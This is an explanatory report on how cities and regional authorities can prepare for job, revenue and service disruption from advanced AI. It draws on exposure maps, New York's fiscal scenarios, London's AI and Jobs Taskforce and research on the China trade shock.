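# How Cities and Communities Can Prepare for Disruption from Advanced AI

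## What local governments control and what they are preparing for

Local governments are the cities, towns, counties, boroughs and regional authorities below the level of a nation, state or province. They supply water, fight fires, approve new buildings and, in many places, run libraries and help people who are out of work. Some have begun to plan for disruption from advanced AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that can do much skilled work, including the stronger systems that developers expect soon. Residents may lose their jobs, and local governments may lose the tax revenue from those jobs. AI-generated messages may overwhelm public offices and local debate. Essential services may also fail, because they run on ageing software or depend on a few technology companies, while AI makes attacks easier.

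At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available AI systems, including OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable models, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can act as agents, working out the steps toward a goal and carrying them out with a browser and other programs, without a person directing each one. Few people use them this way yet. In *NYC Is Not Ready for the AI That's Already Here*, Mark Levine (2026), the city's comptroller (its elected chief financial officer), argued that this gap between what AI can do and how people use it would greatly disrupt New York even if AI progress stopped now, which he does not expect.

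### Three disruptions

More than a million people commute into Manhattan each day, many of them to jobs in accounting, law, finance, consulting or design. These jobs have high exposure, meaning that AI could do or speed up a large share of their tasks. High exposure does not necessarily mean displacement, which is the loss of a job because a person is no longer needed to do the work. In September 2026 Levine reported no significant rise in layoffs in New York. But job growth had stopped, postings had fallen in the most exposed careers, and unemployment among residents aged 22 to 27 was higher for people with a degree than for those without one. AI reducing entry-level office work could explain this pattern, but so could a general slump in white-collar hiring, and these figures cannot separate the two.

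City procedures depend on each request, application, complaint or claim taking a person time, and AI agents remove that limit. Levine expects agents to file public-records requests, legal claims and benefit applications, to report supposed frauds, and to contact 311 and 911, the city's lines for services and emergencies, but gives no count of such traffic so far. An office with ten clerks can handle a tenth more letters, but not ten times as many unless machines help read them. AI can also help people deceive voters. Cesar Hernandez, a consultant to cities, described to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, how someone could take phone numbers from public voter records and call one party's voters with the cloned voice of an official, giving them the wrong polling place.

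Cities already depend on AI infrastructure. Los Angeles has given AI-enabled collaboration software to 27,500 employees, according to the United States Conference of Mayors' *Mayors AI Playbook* (2026). A long outage, a steep price rise or a security breach at the supplier could affect all of them at once. Old equipment creates a different weakness in New York, which still runs dozens of mainframes from the 1980s. Levine rates the city's defences against present threats as strong, but the city has not yet hardened its payment, vendor and accounting systems against autonomous AI attackers.

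### Local powers and their limits

Most responses cost money, so budgets and reserves matter early. New York's rainy-day fund, which is money set aside in good years to cover falls in revenue, holds $2 billion against a budget of $126 billion, or less than six days of spending. Levine notes that the city has no pool of money for wage support or large-scale retraining. English councils may not borrow for day-to-day spending, so they must balance their budgets or draw on reserves. The Institute for Government's *Local government funding in England* reports that usable reserves in the larger authorities fell from 52.7% of a year's service spending in 2021/22 to 34.5% at the end of 2024/25. Almost half of those authorities had drawn down their reserves for at least three years in a row. The English and New York ratios are not directly comparable, because the English one counts all usable reserves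 and the New York one covers a single fund.

Purchasing gives a city influence over its suppliers. The United States Conference of Mayors advises cities to ask whether a contract gives them full access to their raw data, and whether they can export it in a standard format at no cost. Such a clause makes it easier to leave a supplier, though there may be no other company able to run the service. A council can also decide what its own staff may use. Z100 Portland's *Portland City Council To Consider AI Pause* (2026) reported that councillors would consider in December whether to place a moratorium, or temporary halt, on the use of AI in city bureaus. The moratorium would not apply to local companies.

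A local government can use land-use rules to refuse a data centre or attach conditions to it. Christine Baker-Smith, research director of the National League of Cities, an association of American municipalities, wants cities to ask how a data-centre company's resources can support the community it moves into, StateScoop reported in *Economic uncertainty is forcing cities to rethink technology investments, AI and resilience*. That support could include investment in electricity grids, water systems and workforce training. Police forces investigate AI-assisted fraud and have to decide which AI tools to use themselves. Councils can also set terms for the trades they license, within limits that higher governments set.

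A city that owns its water or power utility can keep manual controls and spare equipment. Its emergency managers can rehearse a week without computers. Both build resilience, the ability to keep essential services running through a shock and to recover afterwards. Hernandez predicted that the most damaging cybersecurity failures for cities in 2026 would come from losing operational control of emergency response, transport, utilities and permitting. Money is often the obstacle. Baker-Smith pointed out that water systems run on vulnerable networks, and asked how a city protects them "without lump sums of money".

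Many displaced workers would turn first to job centres, schools and libraries. These can offer training, advice, a computer and a quiet room, though Levine doubts that workforce agencies still know which jobs to train people for. In England, councils cut library spending by 49.1% in real terms between 2009/10 and 2023/24, according to the Institute for Government, as adult and children's social care grew to take up more than two-thirds of their budgets.

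A council exercises many of these powers through formal votes. An ordinance is a binding local law. A resolution only states the council's view or intent, so a resolution against AI layoffs would not bind employers. Whether a council may pass an ordinance depends on the government above it. Under home rule, a state has granted the city a general power to act without permission for each measure. Under pre-emption, state or national law overrides local law, and several governments have used or proposed this for AI.

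Cities usually lack some tools altogether. They do not set interest rates or issue currency, so they cannot stimulate their economies as a central bank can. Most cannot tax income, or can do so only narrowly, so profits from AI do not automatically reach the places that lose jobs to it. Local governments also generally have no authority to inspect an AI developer's models or order changes to them.

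### An American city, an English combined authority and Canada

American cities get their powers from their states, so what they can tax varies from state to state. Many rely heavily on property and sales taxes. New York City also taxes its residents' incomes, so its revenue rises when Wall Street booms and would fall if high-paid office jobs disappeared. Federal grants have become less reliable. In a National League of Cities survey, nearly 70% of mayors said that federal funding had fallen or stayed flat in 2026, and 81% expected the loss of federal infrastructure money to harm local projects.

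An English combined authority is a statutory body that two or more local government areas form together, usually under an elected mayor. The councils beneath it still run libraries and social care. The UK government's *Devolution Framework Explainer Established Mayoral Strategic Authorities* sets out the powers of the most advanced combined authorities. Within set fields, they may do anything an individual can do. This general power of competence is the nearest English parallel to home rule. They direct adult education, though not apprenticeships. Their mayors can take over or refuse large planning applications, add a charge to council tax, and call meetings to which local partners must respond. Many mayors also oversee police and fire services. The authorities' borrowing is capped, and for most purposes they need a minister's consent before they first borrow.

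Most of the money comes from central government, which has loosened its conditions on spending. Seven mayoral authorities now receive an Integrated Settlement, a single allocation that replaces many separate grants, worth £15.9 billion between 2025-26 and 2029-30. An authority can spend as it chooses within each of six themes, including skills and employment support, so a mayor facing sudden office closures could shift training money without a new application to ministers. Reporting requirements still limit this freedom. The National Audit Office's *Devolution in England* (2026) records complaints from these authorities that national priorities shape their agreed targets too strongly; the transport department first proposed 44 indicators and settled for 21.

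From April 2028 mayors will also receive a share of the income tax that their residents pay. Under HM Treasury's *The Fiscal Devolution Roadmap* (2026), rates and thresholds stay the same across England, so mayors gain revenue but no power to change the tax. The title of De Nictolis and Poole's (2026) legal analysis, *Fiscal Capacity without Fiscal Autonomy*, describes this arrangement. The reform also ties a region's budget to local earnings, which job displacement would reduce. *Budget 2026*, by Notes on Local Government (2026), describes a planned safeguard, a funding floor potentially set at 95% of an authority's baseline. If ministers adopt that figure, the Treasury would bear most of a severe local loss.

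Britain collects an unusually small share of its taxes locally for a rich country. In 2022 the share was 5%, compared with 11% in Italy and 14% in France. In Canada, regional and local governments together collected almost half of all taxes, the highest share in the G7. But the provinces collect most of that money, and they also decide by law what cities may tax and regulate. The province is therefore often the government with the means to cushion a local shock.

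### Using AI and preparing for its effects

Municipal AI policy covers two kinds of work, and a city can be good at one without having done anything about the other. The first is using AI in city services, which means buying or building tools for staff and residents, such as a chatbot, a pothole detector or a program that checks building plans. The second is preparing for what happens to residents, revenue and services as AI spreads through the economy, whether or not the city government buys any of it.

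So far most American cities have worked on the first kind. The *Mayors AI Playbook*, which the Conference of Mayors produced with Google, is a good guide to what mayors have been told to do. Its examples include Memphis finding potholes with cameras on public vehicles, Miami drafting zoning letters, and Sullivan County in New York cutting calls to two offices by 62% with a chatbot. The future of work takes up less than two of its 28 pages, and the remedy offered is training, through free or cheap online courses in places such as Pittsburgh and Boulder and AI-powered interview coaching in Cook County, Illinois. The playbook has no plan for a fall in tax revenue, for income support or for a surge in machine-written requests. This emphasis may partly reflect Google's involvement, since the company sells the kind of tools the playbook promotes, but mayors had also asked for examples that were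 easy to deploy.

*Local Economies in Motion* (Rice, 2026), from the National League of Cities, similarly reports that 96% of mayors are interested in using AI, while 10% have assigned staff to it and 9% of local governments have a formal AI policy. At the league's forum, city leaders asked for good practices for deploying AI in government and in small-business support, and one admitted to having no clear sense of how their own city was using it. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared thirty government AI systems and found that federal agencies mostly used them for control, such as border checks and tax enforcement, while municipalities mostly used them for everyday operations and contact with residents. Dedyaev chose the cases to find patterns and does not present them as a representative sample, so the study supports the general picture but does not show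 how common these uses are.

Using AI and preparing for disruption from it overlap. New York's technology office uses an AI security platform to reduce 100 billion weekly cyber threats to 50 or 60 events that staff can examine, which makes the city harder to disable. A chatbot that answers routine questions might also help an office handle a surge of automated questions. But it could also make the city more reliant on one supplier, so the number of AI projects a city has is a poor measure of its readiness.

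London has gone further towards preparation. In January 2026 its mayor, Sadiq Khan, warned of "an era of mass unemployment", according to The Express Tribune's *AI risks 'mass unemployment' in London* (2026). In April he appointed the chair of an advisory AI and Jobs Taskforce with members from business, trade unions and the AI industry. The taskforce will study how work is changing, who is being left behind and how to protect routes into work, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor announces tech pioneer Baroness Lane-Fox as Chair of new London AI* (2026). New York had also begun to turn its warnings into a strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers and consumers, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

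Other mayors hope to influence the technology itself. Ten cities, including Bogotá, Buenos Aires, Kyiv, Nairobi and Tokyo, founded the Mayors AI Forum in April 2026 to gain a say in how companies develop AI and governments regulate it, as Government Technology reported in *International Mayors AI Forum Looks to Wield Local Influence* (2026). Together they represent more than 100 million residents. The forum lets the mayors speak directly to developers but gives them no legal power over those companies.

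### What different kinds of evidence can show

No city has yet been through the full disruption that these plans anticipate, so the case for any measure must rely on several kinds of evidence. Most of the recent work is American or British. A forecast such as Khan's warning can help a treasurer decide how large a reserve to hold, but it cannot show that the predicted event will happen.

Natural experiments are often the best evidence of how job losses affect a place. They compare places or people hit by an event with similar ones that were not, without random assignment. Researchers can use them to trace the harm from a factory closure over decades, but the places may have differed from the start, and AI may not follow the same course. Simple before-and-after figures are weaker evidence. Rice cites Stanford research in which firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10% over the next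 two years, but firms that were already growing may have been more likely to adopt it.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who receives a programme such as cash payments or retraining, so a large enough trial can show what effect the programme had. Researchers cannot easily use a trial to predict what would happen if a whole region lost work at once and thousands of people who had completed the same retraining course applied for the same few vacancies.

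Disaster research can identify what helped communities recover from floods and earthquakes, although those shocks usually end sooner than an economic decline. Incident reports can reconstruct, step by step, how an attack or outage stopped a service, but they cannot show how common such failures are because many victims never publish one. Legal texts establish what a government may do, but not whether anyone enforces the rules.

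An audit can check that last point by comparing what an authority did with what it was supposed to do, but only for the questions the auditors chose. When the National Audit Office examined English devolution in 2026, it covered funding and accountability but left out workforce skills and economic growth, the two subjects that a mayor worried about AI would most want examined.

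## Forecasts of local job and revenue losses, and the data so far

Most forecasts of what AI will do to a city's jobs begin with an exposure score, an estimate of how much of the work there AI could do or speed up. Researchers calculate this score from lists of tasks and employment statistics, not from watching people at work, and their choices of method explain much of the disagreement between published maps of exposure.

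### Building an exposure score

The calculation starts with the tasks that make up each occupation. A payroll clerk, for example, checks timesheets, works out deductions and answers questions from staff. People or AI models rate how well current AI could do each task. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, began with about 30,000 tasks for the index that London's City Hall uses. Workers judged how far AI could automate some of them in a real workplace, and experts reviewed the answers. Two language models then scored the remaining tasks, using the reviewed ratings as a guide.

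*London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (Dwan-O'Reilly, 2026) then scores each occupation using the average and spread of its task ratings. Bookkeepers have high exposure ratings on almost every task, which puts them in Level 4, the most exposed group. Accountants are in Level 3 because AI can do many of their tasks but still finds some important ones hard, and those may be enough to keep a person in the job.

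The last step is to weight each occupation's score by the number of local workers in it. For example, suppose a town has 1,000 workers, of whom 200 are office clerks with a score of 60% and 800 are care workers with a score of 10%. The clerks contribute 120 to the total and the care workers 80, so the town's exposure is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. If the town had 800 clerks and 200 care workers instead, its exposure would be 50%. Neither figure depends on whether any of the workers have used AI.

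*The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, uses this method for its map. It matches ratings that OpenAI produced in 2023 to 738 occupations and multiplies them by local employment. An occupation gets the same rating everywhere, so a legal secretary in Toledo counts as much as one in Manhattan, and places differ on the map only because their mix of jobs differs.

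### Why the maps disagree

On the Brookings map, 43% of workers in San Jose could see AI change at least half of their tasks, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. The average is 35% in highly urban counties and 30% in rural ones. This reverses the pattern of earlier automation, which disrupted small towns and manufacturing areas most. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found a larger gap among its members, with 32% of urban workers exposed and 21% of others. In countries including Colombia, Greece and Romania, the gap can exceed 17 percentage points.

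Estimates of AI exposure for a single city can differ widely. Dwan-O'Reilly's City Hall study estimates that at least 46% of London's workers, about 2.4 million people, are in occupations with some exposure, compared with 38% across the UK. Only 6%, or 313,000 people, are in Level 4 occupations, and almost nine in ten of those do administrative work. City AM's *London workers most exposed to AI jobs cull* reports a later OECD estimate of nearly four in five London jobs. The OECD counted jobs that are highly exposed now or will be soon, while the City Hall figure reflects what AI could do in early 2025.

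Exposure scores fall sharply when researchers count what people already use AI for. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) mapped county exposure using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, giving double weight to uses in which the model completes a task with little human input. In the highly exposed counties they highlight, including Manhattan and Santa Clara County in California, 14% to 19% of workers are in occupations where people already use AI more to automate work than to assist with it. Santa Clara's score on the older, task-based map was 42.8%. Part of the difference is that people don't use AI for everything it can do. The newer map also relies on data from one company's product, which may be more popular in some trades than in others.

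Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, measured exposure by wages instead of jobs. They simulated 151 million American workers in 3,000 counties, listed the skills each occupation needs, and matched these to more than 13,000 AI tools. A skill counts as automatable if a tool exists that a language model could use to perform it. In computing and technology jobs, where most AI use was at the time, such skills account for 2.2% of the country's wages. Adding administrative, financial and professional work brings the figure to 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion a year.

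Their published comparisons are between states, and some contradict the Brookings work. They rank Delaware, South Dakota and Utah above California because finance and administration make up more of those states' economies. California is among the leaders on the Claude-based map, and a governor in South Dakota would draw opposite conclusions from the two rankings.

The Iceberg rankings are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Chopra and colleagues used their 2.2% measure for technology jobs to sort states into three groups by predicted exposure, then sorted them again by actual Claude use. 69% of states landed in the same group both times, compared with about a third expected by chance, but this does not validate the larger figure that reorders the states. The differences between states are also so small that Ohio could rank above or below Tennessee, which scores 11.6%, because the paper gives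 Ohio's score as both 11.8% and 11.34%.

The maps all show that AI can do more of the work in an office than on a building site or in a care home. Their makers all acknowledge that exposure is not the same as displacement. GLA Economics' *Summary of evidence considered by the Mayor’s AI and Jobs Taskforce* (2026) reports that AI raises productivity on some legal tasks by 50% to 130%. A law firm could respond by hiring fewer trainees, or it could cut its prices, win more clients and hire more trainees. Its exposure score would be the same in both cases.

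AI may also affect wages before it affects the number of jobs. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, a 2026 study of the city's neighbourhoods, found that areas highly exposed to AI gained skilled workers after the release of ChatGPT, while pay there stagnated. The study attributes this to AI making some expert skills less scarce just as more people were competing to sell them. This is an association, and other changes in Beijing's economy could have contributed, but a city that counted only jobs would have missed the stagnation in pay.

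None of these maps identifies places that depend on one call centre or on outsourced office work, although Brookings lists customer service among the routine work that AI puts at risk. A county average could hide the risk to a town with one large employer of this kind. The timing is also uncertain, because the taskforce's research found that routine work in London's financial and legal firms faces faster offshoring. Some outsourcing centres could therefore gain work from London before they lose it to AI.

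### Who could recover from losing a job

Two people whose jobs are equally exposed to AI can have very different prospects if they lose them. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to measure this difference, which they call adaptive capacity. They scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of the American workforce, on workers' savings, age, local population density, and how well their skills transfer to growing occupations. Research on past job losses supports using each factor. For instance, workers aged 55 to 64 who lost jobs in the Great Recession were about 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44.

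Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, report that 37.1 million Americans work in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. Most of them, 26.5 million, have above-median adaptive capacity, including software developers, lawyers and financial managers. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. They are mostly office clerks, secretaries and receptionists, and 86% are women.

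Accounting for workers' ability to adapt changes which places look vulnerable. San Jose and Seattle have some of the largest concentrations of exposed workers who could probably adapt. The highest shares of exposed workers with poor prospects are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in small state capitals such as Carson City, Nevada. Mark Muro, one of the researchers, pointed out in Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026) that work at universities and in state governments is largely administrative. Even so, these vulnerable occupations account for at most 6.9% of workers in any metropolitan area, compared with 3.9% nationally.

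The measure is probably least reliable in the case that most worries cities, where AI affects many related occupations at once. Most of the evidence behind it comes from local layoffs, after which displaced workers could look for similar jobs elsewhere. Transferable skills would help less if those similar jobs were disappearing too. American manufacturing regions had a version of this problem when competition from Chinese imports hurt neighbouring employers at the same time.

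London's taskforce commissioned a similar analysis from the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body. Just over half of London's jobs combine relatively high exposure with above-average adaptive capacity. About 600,000 Londoners, mostly in clerical and administrative work that pays less than the London median, have higher exposure and less capacity to adapt. The institute credits the city's large and varied job market for much of its resilience. But research listed by the London Datastore, City Hall's statistics site, found that opportunities to move between jobs had declined sharply since 2024, so the scores may overstate that resilience.

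People can be worse off without losing a job. In *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, Muro and colleagues (2026) counted more than 15 million American workers without four-year degrees in jobs highly exposed to AI. Nearly 11 million of them are in occupations that have traditionally led to better-paid ones. If employers stop filling jobs in these occupations, current workers may keep theirs while the people who would have followed them are not hired.

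### New York's five scenarios

The New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (May 2026) goes beyond measuring exposure to AI and estimates how AI could affect the city's jobs and tax revenue. It builds on four national scenarios from Moody's Analytics, an economic forecasting firm, each with its own path for growth, employment and share prices. The comptroller's economists added a fifth scenario, with heavier losses of well-paid office work. They gave it a 5% probability and lowered the baseline scenario's probability from 40% to 35% to offset it. They then used their own models of the city to estimate local jobs, wages, Wall Street profits and tax revenue under each scenario.

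In the baseline scenario, called the AI-Empowered Economy, AI gradually replaces some jobs and improves others, and New York adds about 52,000 private-sector jobs a year. In the AI Falls Flat scenario, companies find they have overspent on data centres, share prices fall by almost 35%, and a short recession follows. City tax revenue drops by $3.4 billion in one year but nearly catches up with the baseline by 2030.

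The Job Replacement scenario is slower and lasts longer. AI takes over routine office work quickly, and by 2030 the city has 96,000 fewer private-sector jobs than in the baseline. Wall Street profits are still higher throughout, helped by rising share prices in 2026 and falling interest rates through 2030. Stronger profit margins support business income taxes, but personal income tax revenue weakens, and total revenue stalls rather than collapsing. The Productivity Boon scenario resembles the internet boom of the late 1990s, with faster growth in both wages and profits.

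The worst case, AI Shockwave, combines rapid job losses with a fall in Wall Street profits. The city loses 111,000 private-sector jobs in 2027, nearly three in five of them in office industries. By the first quarter of 2029 it has 259,000 fewer than in the baseline. Tax revenue through fiscal 2030 is about $14 billion lower.

The comptroller's figures can be used to calculate an average loss. The last column below shows each scenario's probability multiplied by its effect on tax revenue.

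| Scenario | Probability | Private-sector jobs against baseline | Tax revenue against baseline, through fiscal 2030 | Probability × tax effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Empowered Economy | 35% | – | – | $0 |
| AI Falls Flat | 25% | 135,000 fewer (2027, low point) | −$9 billion | −$2.25 billion |
| Job Replacement | 20% | 96,000 fewer (2030) | −$5.5 billion | −$1.10 billion |
| Productivity Boon | 15% | 28,000 more (2030) | +$8 billion | +$1.20 billion |
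| AI Shockwave | 5% | 259,000 fewer (2029, low point) | −$14 billion | −$0.70 billion |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **−$2.85 billion** |

The AI Falls Flat scenario accounts for more than half of the expected loss, before counting the gain from a boom. If these figures are right, a city worried about its budget has as much reason to watch the stock market as the job market.

### The case for larger reserves

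New York expected to hold $7.2 billion in reserves at the end of fiscal 2026. That is more than twice the average loss of about $2.9 billion, so a treasurer who planned only for the average would see no reason to save more.

An AI Shockwave would cost the city almost twice its reserves. Judging by the yearly figures, the reserves would run out during fiscal 2029. AI Falls Flat would cost about $1.8 billion more than the reserves. The two scenarios have a combined probability of 30%.

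The comptroller wants reserves of 16% of tax revenue, or $13.5 billion. Only the loss in the Shockwave scenario would exceed that, by about half a billion dollars. The probability-weighted loss that reserves could not cover would then fall from about $790 million to $25 million.

The case for saving more therefore rests on the costly outcomes that are less likely than the baseline, and it holds even if the worst probably won't happen. If the Shockwave became more likely and the baseline correspondingly less so, the average loss would not exceed today's reserves until the Shockwave's probability reached about 36%. By then the city would have spent years exposed to a large risk that was not apparent from the average.

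This arithmetic is simpler than a real budget. Revenue below the baseline does not automatically create a deficit, because a council can cut planned spending, though demand for help would rise at the same time. The reserves are also less flexible than they appear, because only $2 billion is in the rainy-day fund. The other $5.2 billion is in a trust for retired workers' health benefits, which the city has used as a reserve before. The comptroller's office based the 16% target on revenue losses in past recessions, not on the AI scenarios, so it would be sensible protection even if AI had little effect.

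The model covers taxes on personal and business income, sales and property transactions, which bring in about $43.6 billion of the city's $84.4 billion in tax revenue. It leaves out the annual property tax, which responds to the economy with a delay. That delay helps the city in an ordinary recession, but if employers permanently needed less office space, property tax revenue could start to fall just as the city's reserves ran out. There was no sign of falling demand for office space when the scenarios were published. Manhattan companies leased 32% more of it in 2025 than in 2024.

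The probabilities are judgements, and they are becoming outdated. The economists drew up the scenarios before the war in Iran and published them before the release of the AI systems that lead the field at the end of 2026. They gave the Shockwave a 5% probability because AI investment and use were already growing quickly. They deliberately made it less severe than a widely read scenario of a "global intelligence crisis". Faster progress since May is a reason to raise the 5%, but by how much is a guess. Each five percentage points of probability moved from the baseline to the Shockwave would add $700 million to the average loss.

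### Hiring and layoffs so far

The employment figures for 2025 and 2026 show weak hiring, especially of young people, and a growing number of companies naming AI as a reason for job cuts, but nothing like a Shockwave.

In the year to March 2026, unemployment was only slightly higher among young New Yorkers with degrees (7.3%) than among those without (7.1%). It was the first time on record that graduates had done worse, partly because unemployment among non-graduates had fallen substantially over two years. It is also unclear whether New York's employers were ahead in using AI. In a federal survey in early April, 16.8% of businesses in the state used it, compared with 19.8% nationally. But the state accounted for about 9% of American use of Claude, with only 6% of the country's jobs.

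London's young people are in a worse position. Unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds was just under 25% in November 2026, the highest in nine years, according to *Can London get the best of AI* (Wright, 2026). They are also more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI, with Euronews (2026) reporting a share of 52% among workers aged 16 to 29, against 39% among those aged 50 and over.

Witnesses told the London Assembly that vacancies had fallen, particularly for entry-level roles. Cracknell (2026), in *Impact of AI on London job opportunities ‘uncertain’*, reports that one witness, Oliver Nash of the Institute for the Future of Work, thought AI's part in this "remains uncertain". The institute's survey of employers found entry-level hiring broadly stable, with no clear link between adopting AI and hiring fewer junior staff. Among firms that had changed their entry-level roles, more had added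 such roles than removed them.

Employers are more pessimistic about the future. The Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, a professional body for human resources staff, surveyed more than 2,000 senior decision-makers. Over the next three years, 40% expected to cut early-career recruitment and 27% expected to increase it. These percentages don't show how many jobs would be affected, and many of the employers were still experimenting with AI.

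International figures are also mixed. HRreview's *London named world's most AI-exposed jobs market* reports that the OECD found employment had grown in highly exposed occupations, but that younger workers in the most exposed ones had fared worse than those in less exposed work. Both findings could be true if employers are keeping or adding experienced staff while hiring fewer beginners.

The most dramatic numbers come from announced layoffs. Employers had cited AI for 142,393 job cuts by the end of November 2026, according to Challenger, Gray and Christmas, an American firm that counts announced layoffs. That was 21% of all cuts and 2.6 times as many as at the same point in 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). In November, after three quiet months, insurers and consumer-goods makers announced cuts, as well as technology companies.

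These are the reasons employers chose to give. One executive may cite automation rather than falling sales when talking to investors, while another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of a backlash. In a survey of about 750 finance chiefs earlier in the year, the estimated overall effect of AI on employment through 2026 was less than 0.4%. Unlike a count of layoffs, that estimate allows for hiring elsewhere in the economy.

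### Why the cause is hard to establish locally

As in New York, a general slump could explain London's weak hiring just as well as AI could. The city's job market had been weakening since the recovery from the pandemic, and high interest rates or lower sales would discourage the same employers from hiring.

Jobs that employers never advertise are very hard to count. Some participants in the taskforce's consultations described a "hidden labour market contraction", in which firms freeze recruitment instead of making people redundant. Freelance designers and photographers reported fewer commissions and lower fees, but official statistics may not show this change because these freelancers are still in work. The managers who decide to freeze recruitment may also be in another city or country and have no contact with local officials.

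Statistics become less reliable as the area gets smaller. A national survey may include only a few recent graduates from any one city, so a handful of answers can change their estimated unemployment rate. A better test of AI's effect would track occupations more and less exposed to AI in the same city, and compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, which would remove some effects of the general economy. This test requires data on which firms use AI and what they use it for, and few local governments can require companies to provide that data.

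### State rules for reporting AI layoffs

Some American states have started to ask employers directly whether layoffs are related to AI, mostly through existing laws, known as WARN acts, that require large employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. New York State added a question about AI to its form in 2025. Over the next year, no employer filed a notice citing AI, Giella reports. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told her that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Employers announced tens of thousands of AI-related job cuts nationally over the same period, so the lack of such notices in New York reflects the form more than the job market.

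A California law signed in September 2026 requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, and directs the state's employment department to publish a summary every quarter. It takes effect in July 2027. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law does not change the size thresholds, the 60 days' notice or the penalties. The summaries will therefore leave out layoffs below the thresholds. Connecticut's version took effect in October 2026. A New Jersey bill would require companies to report AI job cuts and reward those that retrain workers, according to Bergeron's *Zwicker pitches AI jobs bill* (2026).

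Layoff notices do not count jobs that companies leave unfilled. New York's AI Labor Information Act would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many people AI had displaced, how many positions they had chosen not to refill because of it, and how many jobs it had created. Companies would decide for themselves which of these changes to attribute to AI. The state would publish the results by industry, region and business size, giving cities figures they currently lack. The legislature had passed the bill, but it was still awaiting the governor's signature in late August 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

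### What London's taskforce has produced

London cannot require employers to report, so its taskforce proposed combining existing information. It delivered its recommendations on 21 July 2026 after three months of work, including 21 consultations with 144 organisations and a survey of more than 1,200 people. The taskforce found that AI was changing tasks and narrowing career paths but had not yet caused widespread job losses, and that an "AI jobs apocalypse" was not inevitable. These findings were less alarming than Mayor Sadiq Khan's January warning of mass unemployment.

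Khan accepted all three main proposals. An Early Action System will combine job advertisements, official statistics and reports from employers to identify occupations in trouble before unemployment rises. An AI at Work Partnership will encourage employers and unions to redesign jobs together. A Future Ready Guarantee will give young people a way to demonstrate skills such as judgement and communication that employers have agreed to recognise. The first visible result should be a public dashboard, which Khan's policy chief said would launch in the New Year.

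London's funding is modest and does not closely match the evidence on who needs help. The Mayor of London's *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (2026) lists £18 million for young people and £12 million to help small and medium-sized businesses use AI. About £10.5 million of the money for young people extends a programme for about 6,000 who are not in work, education or training, at roughly £1,750 each. Another £7.3 million goes to careers advice in schools and colleges. None of the funding is specifically for the 600,000 mostly clerical workers who have the fewest alternatives, according to the taskforce's research. Many of them are in mid-career and would need help changing occupation more than help starting one.

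City Hall also lacks some of the powers it would need to provide such help. The taskforce wants the national government to give London more freedom over skills funding and to test incentives for employers that move staff into new roles instead of dismissing them. It has also asked for London to keep part of the public money saved when its programmes get people into work. In July Khan asked to meet the minister for AI to discuss these proposals.

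## What earlier economic shocks did to communities

London is preparing for job losses that have mostly not happened. Factory towns, coalfields and garrison towns have already had large job losses, and economists have followed some of these places for twenty years or more. The natural experiment they have studied in most detail is the growth of Chinese imports after 1990.

### Measuring the China trade shock

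Between 1991 and 2007, the share of American spending on goods that went to Chinese imports rose from 0.6% to 4.6%. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) studied how this affected 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where most residents also work. The paper divided each industry's growth in imports from China among the zones according to their shares of the country's workers in that industry. It then added up each zone's portions and divided the total by the zone's number of workers.

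Suppose a town has 10,000 workers and employs 1% of America's furniture makers. If furniture imports from China grow by $3 billion, the town's exposure is $30 million, or $3,000 per worker. A town with as many factory workers making something China did not export would have no exposure. Comparing such towns let the economists separate the effect of Chinese competition from the general decline of manufacturing.

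Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, which may help local factories too. To isolate the increase that came from China's growing capacity, the economists predicted each zone's exposure from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. They also found that the zones later hit by Chinese imports had not already been losing more factory jobs than other zones over the 1970s and 1980s together.

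The table gives the estimated effect of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade. Imports in the median zone grew by $890 per worker in the 1990s, and at more than twice that pace from 2000 to 2007.

| Outcome | Effect of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker |
|---|---|
| Working-age adults employed in manufacturing | −0.60 percentage points |
| Working-age adults with any job | −0.77 percentage points |
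| Working-age adults unemployed | +0.22 percentage points |
| Working-age adults neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 percentage points |
| Average weekly wage | −0.76% |
| Wage and salary income per working-age adult | −$549 a year |
| Government benefits per resident | +$58 a year |

Most of the fall in employment came from people leaving the labour force, so the local unemployment rate understated the damage. Adults who had never been to college lost almost three times as much employment as those who had. Wages fell mainly outside manufacturing, probably because laid-off factory workers competed for jobs in shops and on building sites while local customers had less to spend. The economists found no clear sign that residents moved away.

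Extra benefits replaced only a small part of the lost pay. About one in ten people who lost work went on to receive federal disability insurance, which most recipients keep until they retire or die. House values and local governments' property tax revenue also fell in exposed areas, according to research by Leo Feler and Mine Senses cited in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021).

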